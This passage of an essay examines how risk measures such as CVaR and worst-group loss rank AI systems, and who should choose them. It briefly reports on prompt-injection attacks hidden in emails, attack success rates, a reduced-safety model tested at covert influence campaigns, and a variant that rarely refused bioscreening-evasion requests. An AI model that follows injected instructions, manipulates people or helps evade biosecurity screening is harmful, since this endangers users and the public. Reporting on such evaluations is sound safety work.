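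This ranking is complete only because the formula squares the gaps and gives every α the same weight, which is as much a decision as picking a spectrum. The result happens to match the order under φ(u) = 2u, but someone who cares mainly about the worst group would still choose B. A system's average ratio also depends on which other systems are in the comparison.

Nitsure and colleagues applied the method to single answers, not groups. To rank 12 language models on 5,000 instructions, they merged eight automatic quality metrics into one score per answer, tested the differences between models for statistical significance, and combined the pairwise results with a Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. Flan-T5 came close to last in this ranking but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard score that counts how often a model beats the others, not how badly it does when it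 loses.

In a second test, they collected about 200,000 completions from each of five open models and scored them for toxicity. MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked best and Llama 2 70B worst. First-order dominance, which compares quantiles instead of tail averages, gave the same ranking, so focusing on the tail made no difference here. The result did depend on the prompts, since Llama 2 7B stood out instead of MPT when only harmless prompts were used.

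It may be more honest to leave some systems unranked. Abhishek and colleagues compared their 11 models prompt by prompt and found clear overall differences, but Kendall's W, which would be 1 if the models came in the same order on every prompt, was only 0.18. They favour grouping the models into tiers, since some neighbouring models did not differ significantly. The mean and the CVaR at α = 0.05 agreed on almost every pair, as they would under dominance, but agreement at two points can't establish dominance because the curves might cross twice in between.

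### A model with a caution setting

Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, start from a practical problem. An engineer trains a medical model on data from European hospitals, without knowing where doctors will use it or how cautious they will want to be. The usual solution is for the engineer to guess. Their alternative, imprecise learning, trains one model that takes α as an extra input, and the operator sets α at deployment. (They use λ = 1 − α.)

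Each training step works roughly as follows:

1. Draw several values of α and set the model to each in turn.
2. For each value, measure the average loss in every training context and calculate the CVaR across contexts.
3. Work out which change to the model's parameters would lower each CVaR fastest.
4. Combine these changes into one that lowers all the CVaRs, and apply it.

The unusual fourth step combines the changes that would lower each objective fastest. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the change (3, −1) lowers the average loss fastest while (−1, 1) lowers the worst-case loss fastest. An equal mix, (1, 0), improves the average but makes the worst case worse. Mixing 30% of the first change with 70% of the second gives (0.2, 0.4), which improves both at the same rate. The algorithm searches for the mix that gives the shortest vector, because a small step along it never worsens any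 objective. In practice, it searches only a limited family of mixes and estimates the changes from samples, so this guarantee is approximate.

Singh and colleagues judge each model by its maximum regret, which is the largest gap, at any α, between the model's CVaR and that of a model trained for exactly that α. One test used 250 simulated training contexts, where the correct slope of a line was close to 1 in some and close to −1 in others. In another, models trained on the four seasons of one year predicted hourly bicycle rentals in the four seasons of the next.

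| Training | Maximum regret, simulated data | Maximum regret, bicycle rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, average loss | 6.18 | 4.81 |
| Fixed model, worst-case loss | 2.01 | 0.66 |
| Adjustable model | 0.87 | 0.42 |

Training a non-adjustable model for the worst case gives most of the improvement over average-case training. The mixing step accounts for only part of the remaining improvement. In a separate run on simulated data, an adjustable model trained on evenly drawn values of α had a maximum regret of 0.94, compared with 0.56 for the full method.

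The adjustable model can also make better use of the data. At a small α, CVaR ignores the data from every context outside the tail, which is wasteful when there are only four contexts. A model that learns all the levels together can use those data, and on the bicycle rental data it did better at cautious settings than models trained for those settings alone.

### The coloured digits

Singh and colleagues also compared their method with standard ones on the task of separating low coloured handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). Shape matches the recorded label 75% of the time in every context. Colour also predicts the label, but the share of red digits labelled "high" varies from 0% to 100% across contexts. In seven of the ten training contexts that share is 14% or less, so a model can do well on most of the training data by treating red as a sign of "low".

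The next table gives accuracy at the two extremes, where a method that used colour perfectly would score 100%. The last column gives the largest gap, across 11 test contexts, between a method's accuracy and the best possible accuracy.

| Method | No red digits labelled "high" | All red digits labelled "high" | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 28.3 | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 75.5 | 45.9 |
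| Adjustable model | 95.8 | 70.3 | 29.7 |

(The paper prints shortfalls of 72.7 and 46.9 for ERM and group DRO, one point more than its accuracies imply.)

The comparison favours the adjustable model, because its row is for an operator who picks a suitable α for each context. The operator uses α = 1 where the context resembles most of the training data, and a value near 0 where it doesn't. ERM and group DRO each use one fixed model in every context. An operator with the same knowledge could keep both fixed models, using ERM where at most 40% of red digits are labelled "high" and group DRO elsewhere. The largest shortfall would then be 24.5 points, compared with 29.7 for the adjustable model. The adjustable model would still be more accurate in the four contexts where that share is between 40% and 70%.

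Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may struggle to state how cautious they are, and that it is still unclear how to match a level of caution to a particular context. A doctor at a new hospital may not know whether its patients resemble the majority of the training data.

No setting of the adjustable model helps if the training data contain nothing like the new context. When the red share was 10% or 20% in training and 90% in testing, the model was only 28.4% accurate, about the same as ERM. Adding a penalty for the variance of losses across contexts raised accuracy to 71.4%. That penalty makes the objective violate monotonicity, so Williamson and Menon's axioms exclude the resulting measure, and the developer had to add the penalty before training.

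### A language model with the same setting

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (September 2026) applies the idea to the reward training of language models. Most of the model stays frozen, but the researchers add five small sets of adjustments to its attention layers, which relate words to one another. A small network converts α into a blend of the five. Another network predicts, for each prompt, the threshold *t* at which the tail begins, so training can use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, this requires about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than training for one fixed α.

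The researchers trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the values in between. For every test prompt, they generated 64 answers and averaged the safety scores of the worst fraction α. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where a higher score means safer answers:

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | −2.70 | −2.53 | −2.48 | −2.26 |
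| Told α in the prompt, no training | 1.10 | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.76 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 only | 5.68 | 6.73 | 7.67 | 8.86 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 only | 8.59 | 8.79 | 9.17 | 9.25 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.63 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.42 |
| Adjustable model | 8.68 | 8.85 | 9.20 | 9.44 |

The adjustable model matches the four separately trained ones, which is what the researchers wanted to show. But the model trained only at α = 0.1 is within 0.2 points of it everywhere, a gap no larger than the variation between training runs. A developer could have trained only that cautious model and lost almost nothing on this test. The adjustable setting seems more useful for finishing film reviews on a positive note. On that task, the smallest model scored 0.90 at α = 0.8 when it was adjustable and 0.79 when it was trained at α = 0.1, though the results varied a great deal between runs.

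The setting does change the model's behaviour. With the smallest model, raising α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the safety score of the worst 20% of answers from 8.55 to 6.12. An operator would accept that drop only in return for more helpful or varied answers, but the researchers scored safety, toxicity and sentiment, not helpfulness or variety. The scores also came mainly from the same automatic models that supplied the training reward. When another language model judged safety, it chose the separately trained models over the adjustable one in 52 to 56% of comparisons.

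This α controls the tail of answers to each prompt, and training then averages over prompts. The objective is the within-group CVaR described earlier, with each prompt as a group. Lowering α won't give an operator equal service for Zulu and English speakers, because the objective doesn't account for differences between prompts.

### Publishing the whole curve

An evaluator can postpone the choice without training anything, by publishing CVaR at every α. For the four chatbots, the curve passes through these points:

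| Chatbot | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 9.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| D | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.25 | 4.0 |

Readers can look up the value at their preferred α, calculate any spectral measure, and see whether one system dominates another. The points where two curves cross also show which disagreements about α change the ranking. The curves for A and B cross at α = 0.5, so people who prefer 0.6 and 0.9 agree that A is better, while people who prefer 0.4 and 0.6 disagree about which is better.

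With only five groups, the curve is a poor substitute for the list of failure rates. Readers can recover the five rates from the curve, but not which group has which rate. A list that names the groups takes up the same space and lets patients see how well the chatbot serves their group. A curve is more useful for thousands of cases or contexts, where the full list would be too long to read.

The curve also needs a confidence band that covers every α at once, like the one in *Quantile Risk Control*. With separate bounds at each α, a vendor could advertise whichever point looked best by luck.

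### What has to be decided first

D's dominance over A depends on each group's weight. If group 5 makes up less than 20% of patients and the other groups are equal in size, A has a lower average than D, so D no longer dominates it. Gemma's dominance over Qwen disappears in the same way if Swahili and Zulu together get 10% of the weight instead of 22%.

The choice of loss can reverse which system dominates. Suppose a needless referral has a loss of 1 and a missed emergency has a loss of 10. All of A's failures are needless referrals, and so are D's, except for one missed emergency per 100 patients in every group. D's losses per 100 patients are then 12, 12, 12, 14 and 15, compared with 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12 for A, so A is better for every group. Nitsure and colleagues likewise had to decide how to combine eight metrics before they could test for dominance.

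A developer who lets operators choose the measure still decides which measures they can choose from. An operator who can vary only the α in CVaR will never rank C first among A, B and C, although a mixture of 70% average and 30% worst-group loss ranks it first. Singh and colleagues considered letting operators weight the training contexts however they liked, but decided against it, partly because operators might favour the easy ones. The fine-tuning paper warns that someone could raise α to make a model less cautious, and recommends limiting users in high-stakes fields to a tested range.

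Dominance also can't determine whether a system is good enough to release. D is the best of the four chatbots under every spectral measure, but if the limit is 5%, it passes on its average loss of 4% and fails on its worst-group loss of 6%.

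## Who should choose the measure, and on what grounds?

At present, the developer usually chooses the measure. Developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model, and they decide how to summarize the results. Operators, regulators and the people a system affects also have a claim to a say. Each of these four groups is well placed to make part of the decision, but not all of it.

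### How system cards sum up safety

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses several summaries. To test how the model handles harmful requests, Anthropic sent it prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported the overall share of harmless responses. This is an average over prompts, so a policy area with more prompts counts for more. In this card, Anthropic explains why it grades strictly but not why it pools the areas and languages, and it refers readers to an earlier card for the method.

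The company reports two figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The first figure, the share of attempts that succeeded, is an average. The second, the share of scenarios with at least one success, takes the worst of the 200 results in each scenario and averages them across scenarios.

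The next table compares three Claude models. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The attack figures are for models with an extra safeguard that screens for injected instructions.

| Summary | Fable 5.1 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses not graded harmless, model alone | 5.33 | 3.33 | 3.66 | Sonnet, Opus, Fable |
| Responses not graded harmless, on claude.ai | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.46 | Fable, Sonnet, Opus |
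| Successful attack attempts | 12.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | Fable, Sonnet, Opus |
| Scenarios with a successful attack | 90.0 | 87.5 | 100 | Sonnet, Fable, Opus |

The first two rows differ only in deployment context. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, the model works under standing safety instructions that outside developers don't get by default. In that context, Fable 5.1 moves from last place to first.

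Anthropic singles out Fable 5.1's 12.8% as the lowest rate of any model with safeguards on. By scenarios, Sonnet 5 does better, but by only one scenario in 40, which may be chance. The right figure depends on the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and risk detection if they keep trying, which is a reason to count attempts. But it also notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, so counting scenarios makes sense because a single working attack can be used many times. For a different set of attacks, Anthropic gives the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts (0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1), so readers can pick the number that fits their situation.

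Anthropic does justify its decision not to pool the results of its long-conversation tests. It grades each policy area by a separate rubric, so the scores are not comparable. Without the website's instructions, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of the conversations on child safety and 60% of those on suicide and self-harm. With those instructions, the figures were 100% and 94%.

Anthropic's use of the median in another test is harder to defend. The test measured how well a version of the model with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The model tried each scenario eight times, and Anthropic reported the median score. The median is value-at-risk at α = 0.5, so it would stay the same if the most effective campaigns had been even more effective. Those campaigns matter because a real manipulator could run several and expand the best one.

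Pooling results across areas can hide a high failure rate in one of them. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed on more than 25% of those about illegal and controlled substances. When 16 areas are weighted equally, a 25% failure rate in one adds only 1.6 points to the overall failure rate.

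Summaries in words also pool results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on the company's standard safety tests as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's. In long conversations, the new model did better on tests about biological weapons and worse on those about surveillance and influence operations. A reader concerned mainly about surveillance would not consider the two models' results comparable.

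Developers also decide which contexts to include in the average. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, an abridged evaluation of an earlier model, covers harmful-request tests run only in English. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a separate test for users under 18. It also covers monitorability, meaning how easily an overseer can detect misbehaviour, in aggregate and for each test environment.

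### The developer

The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they can examine the responses behind a score. Anthropic traced most of Fable 5.1's deficit against Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Many of the failed responses discouraged drug use, and some public-health workers might call them good advice. An outsider who saw only the 5.33% rate would not know this. Developers are also the only ones who can build a measure into training.

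The main objection is that a developer can pick the measure after seeing the scores. Suppose three vendors sell the chatbots from the earlier sections. Across five equal groups, A's failure rates are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12%, B's are all 6%, and C's are 1, 1, 3, 9 and 9%. A's vendor can advertise its CVaR at α = 0.6, B's vendor its worst-group loss, and C's vendor a mixture of 80% average and 20% worst-group loss. Each vendor can truthfully say that its chatbot ranks first on the measure it advertises, and all three measures satisfy all seven of Williamson and Menon's axioms.

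A developer can answer this objection by publishing the measure and the limit before running the test. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asks for something similar in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He agrees with Anthropic that its newest model does not reach the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but he wants to know what score would have reached it. He describes Anthropic's process as gathering data and then going by feel. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but objects that outsiders can't check it.

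Outside testers help, particularly if they report results for each context separately. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested an early variant of an OpenAI model with one layer of safeguards switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The variant rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, although variants with the full safeguards had refused all along. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The finding concerned a single task, and an average over many tasks could easily have hidden it.

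### The operator

Singh and colleagues, whose adjustable model lets the user set α, give the strongest argument for letting operators choose the measure. Doctors, for example, know their patients and can judge whether a new setting resembles the hospitals that supplied the training data. An engineer could learn this from them by collaborating closely during development, but that is expensive and often impractical, and a model built for one doctor may not suit the next.

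That last point also counts against letting operators choose. If each doctor sets α, two patients with the same symptoms may get different treatment because different doctors were on duty. A hospital can avoid this by setting one value for everyone, but then a manager who doesn't know the patients makes the choice instead of their doctor.

A more serious problem is that operators often don't bear the losses. Knowing the setting doesn't correct for this, and it can make a small group easier to overlook. Suppose group 5 makes up only 5% of one hospital's patients. A's average failure rate there is 2.5%, compared with 6% for B, so the hospital has a good statistical reason to prefer A, even though A's failure rate for group 5 is 12%.

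Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, describe a school that has money for extra teaching and trains a model to predict which students the teaching will help to pass an exam. The school measures success by accuracy, which only partly matches the students' interests because it doesn't reflect which students get the help or how much passing would matter to each of them.

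### The regulator

A regulator can set the measure before anyone has seen a score and require every vendor to use it. It can also protect people who have no influence as customers, such as patients who never see the contract between a hospital and its supplier.

Safety engineers partly answer the usual objection that one rule can't suit both a film recommender and a heart monitor, because they set a lower limit on the same measure when a use is more dangerous. Yu and colleagues describe how these engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure, using a scale called Safety Integrity Levels. The international standard behind the scale has four levels, each ten times as strict as the one below. For safety equipment that operates only occasionally, the target is an average probability of failure.

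Tightening a limit on the average failure rate doesn't stop a system from concentrating its remaining failures on one group. Under a 1% limit, a system can fail one group of patients 20% of the time if that group makes up 5% of patients and the system never fails the others. A regulator who cares about groups needs a separate limit on the failure rate within each group.

### What public bodies have chosen so far

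The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, made the best-known public choice of a risk measure. Banks had used value-at-risk at 99% confidence to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. In 2012 the Committee proposed replacing it with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, because value-at-risk ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. The final standard of 2016 uses 97.5% confidence, a tail fraction of 0.025.

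If losses follow a normal distribution, the old and new rules give almost the same figure: 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for value-at-risk and 2.34 for expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is usually higher when extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts. The close match in the normal case suggests that regulators chose α more for continuity with the old rule than from any theory of how cautious a bank should be. Banks still check their models by counting the days on which losses exceed value-at-risk. Adoption has been slow, and in 2025 the European Union postponed this part of the standard to January 2027.

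The precedent is a better reason to copy the Committee's procedure than to use CVaR for risk profiles. The Committee consulted for years, published its reasons and fixed one tail fraction for every bank before anyone knew the next year's losses. The case for CVaR carries over less well because the tail of a risk profile consists of people whom a system serves badly, not possible losses on one bank's trades.

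American employment law starts from parity in selection rates. Under federal guidelines of 1978, agencies generally treat it as evidence of discrimination if a hiring procedure selects any race, sex or ethnic group at less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another, the ratio is 0.70. The employer can pass by selecting only 43% of the first group, which raises the ratio to 0.81 without selecting anyone else from the second. The four-fifths rule therefore allows levelling down. It is a rule of thumb, and an employer can defend a lower ratio by showing that the procedure is relevant to the job. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue under the statute, which the order could not repeal.

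New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, applies the same ratio to software that screens job applicants. An independent auditor must calculate it every year by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must publish the results. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it requires a profile but leaves readers to judge it. Auditors may leave groups with less than 2% of the data out of the ratios, which avoids noisy figures but means the smallest groups may have no published ratio. In December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective.

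The EU AI Act doesn't name a risk measure. It requires developers to test high-risk systems, including those that triage emergency patients, against metrics and probability thresholds they defined beforehand. The data they use must suit the people and setting the system will serve, and the instructions they provide must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These duties imply a published profile and a limit set in advance, but a developer could meet them with the average, CVaR or the worst-group loss. The duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027.

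### The people affected

Choosing a measure requires a judgement about how to trade one person's loss against another's, and the people who bear the losses have the most obvious claim to make it. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that even an unweighted average takes a position on how benefits should be distributed. They borrow from economics the figure of a social planner, a real or imaginary person who sets weights on behalf of society. In their main formula,

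$$\text{welfare} = E[\,w(x)\,u(x)\,],$$

where u(x) is the benefit to person *x* and w(x) is the weight that the planner gives that person. The planner can use the weights to favour people with low incomes, for example. Weights fixed in advance can't reproduce CVaR, though, because under CVaR a group's weight depends on how badly the system in question serves it. The formula also leaves open how a real planner would learn what society prefers.

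Voting, the obvious method, can produce a bad choice. Suppose each of the five groups votes for whichever chatbot fails its own members less often. C beats A three to two, with the votes of groups 1, 2 and 5, and beats B three to two, with the votes of groups 1, 2 and 3. C therefore wins, even though it fails groups 4 and 5 at a rate of 9%, has a higher average failure rate than A, and does not rank first under CVaR at any α.

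People could instead vote on the measure, setting aside which group they belong to. This doesn't guarantee an answer either. Imagine a panel of three patients who favour different rules:

| Panel member's rule | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.6 | A, B, C |
| Worst-group loss | B, C, A |
| 80% average, 20% worst-group loss | C, A, B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

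The circle disappears if the panel votes only on the α in CVaR. As α rises, the preferred chatbot in each pair changes just once, at 0.29 for A and C, at 0.50 for A and B, and at 0.72 for B and C. The ranking of the member who favours the middle α therefore wins every vote. If the three members favour 0.2, 0.45 and 0.8, the panel chooses B. But whoever restricted the vote to CVaR ensured that C couldn't win.

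AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, face the same problem when people give conflicting feedback on a model's answers. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that developers should use social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. People can use the theory to identify which methods let a majority impose losses on a minority, and rule out some of those losses before they vote, although the theory can't remove the conflict itself.

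### Dividing the decision

Each of the four parties is suited to a different part of the decision. Affected people are best placed to judge how bad each kind of failure is and what failure rate no group should have to accept. A regulator can turn those judgements into binding ceilings on failure rates and a list of groups for whom every vendor must publish results. Among the systems that meet those ceilings, an operator can choose the one that does best for its own mix of users. The developer can train for whatever measure best helps it meet the ceilings, but must publish the full profile.

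Whoever sets the ceiling has most of the power in this arrangement. With a ceiling of 15% for every group, the operator can choose any of the three chatbots. A ceiling of 10% excludes A, and one of 8% leaves only B. Vendors should therefore give evidence about what is achievable but not set the ceiling.

### Grounds for a choice

Whoever chooses the measure should give the other people affected a reason for the choice, and one ground is who bears the losses. If everyone benefits from a system on most days and occasionally suffers one of its failures, lowering the average loss is good for everyone. But the average doesn't show whether the failures always fall on the same people while others benefit at their expense. Where that happens, the measure should be calculated across groups.

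The distinction can disappear when someone converts failures into money. To show how benchmark scores relate to real harm, Yu and colleagues estimate that unsafe answers might cost a medium-sized platform about $10,000 a year in liability. A company could reasonably use that figure for its budget, but the figure doesn't show how much users lost or which users they were.

Before anyone picks a measure, the loss should also reflect whether errors can be reversed, because an error that someone can notice and undo does less harm. A permanent error leaves no chance to learn from it and repair the damage, which is a reason to set a limit in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, which is an argument about an average. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

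Consent can justify unequal failure rates, but only if people know the rate for their own group. A patient in group 5 who knows about the group's 12% failure rate may still prefer chatbot A to a three-week wait for a doctor, but one who has seen only the 4% average hasn't agreed to the 12% risk. Consent is also a weak justification if refusing means getting no care.

Users' ability to leave has a similar effect. If they can easily switch to a competitor, a developer who serves them badly loses business and has a reason to improve. Users who can't switch need a rule to protect them.

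The amount of data available limits all these choices. A worst-group score based on 30 cases per group is mostly noise, even if the moral case for using it is strong. The chooser can merge small groups, use CVaR over groups, or demand more testing. A lack of data about a group isn't evidence that the system serves it well, so the chooser shouldn't simply leave that group out.

These grounds help decide whether the measure should be computed over groups and whether any group needs a ceiling, but none of them determines the value of α.

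### A translation app for travellers

For a free phone app that translates menus, signs and messages, an average over expected use is a reasonable risk measure. Most errors are minor, and a confused traveller can ask again, point at a picture or open another app. The same person also uses the app many times and gets its benefits along with its failures. The developer can choose this measure, provided that it publishes the error rate for each language so that users know when to be careful.

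A strict group measure could do harm here. Suppose the app translates four languages with a 2% error rate each, and the developer can add a fifth with a 12% error rate. If the score covers only the languages on offer, adding the fifth raises the average error rate from 2% to 4% and the worst-group error rate from 2% to 12%, even though nobody is worse off. The developer could protect its score by refusing to serve speakers of the fifth language.

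The problem is in the profile, which leaves out people without a service. If having no translation counts as a 100% failure rate, the average before the change is 21.6% and the worst-group loss is 100%, and adding the language improves both. A wrong translation can be worse than none, so a warning next to the fifth language would reduce the risk of people trusting it too much.

The same translation software needs a different measure when a hospital uses it to explain an operation to a patient. The patient can't tell whether the translation is wrong, didn't choose the app, and may consent to something irreversible. The choice of measure should therefore depend on how the software is used and not on the technology.

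### A triage system for emergency patients

A program might decide which patients in an emergency department a doctor should see first. If it misses an emergency, the patient may die. Patients can't compare programs or go elsewhere, and they rarely know that a program is involved. These are all reasons for a ceiling for each group, set by a public body after consulting patients.

The public body should first consider the loss, because a missed emergency and a needless alarm are very different failures. A program could avoid every miss by marking everyone as urgent, but that would delay care for the sickest, so the body should limit the rates of both errors. To compare the severity of different misses, it could follow Yu and colleagues, who recommend basing severity scores on an established framework, such as trauma medicine's Abbreviated Injury Scale.

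Suppose three programs raise equally few needless alarms. The department sees 10,000 emergencies a year, divided equally among five groups.

| Program | Missed in groups 1 to 4 | Missed in group 5 | Emergencies missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 6% | 200 |
| R | 2% | 3% | 220 |
| Q | 2.5% | 2.5% | 250 |

Program P has the lowest average loss, and Q has the lowest worst-group loss. If the department set a ceiling of 5% for every group and chose the program with the lowest average among those that met it, it would choose R.

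The ceiling increases the total number of missed emergencies. Compared with P, R prevents 60 in group 5 but causes 80 in the other groups, and someone has to defend the 20 extra misses in public. A possible defence is that group 5's patients face six times the risk of everyone else under P and cannot avoid it. Moving from R to Q would prevent only ten more misses in group 5 and cause 40 more in the other groups, which is much harder to defend. Setting the ceiling above the lowest achievable rate makes it possible to choose R over P without going on to Q.

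The department also needs evidence that R meets the ceiling. If a test of 400 emergencies from group 5 finds 12 misses, the observed miss rate is 3% and the 95% upper confidence bound is just under 5%. If a test of 100 emergencies finds three misses, the observed rate is the same, but the bound is about 7.6%, so R has not yet passed.
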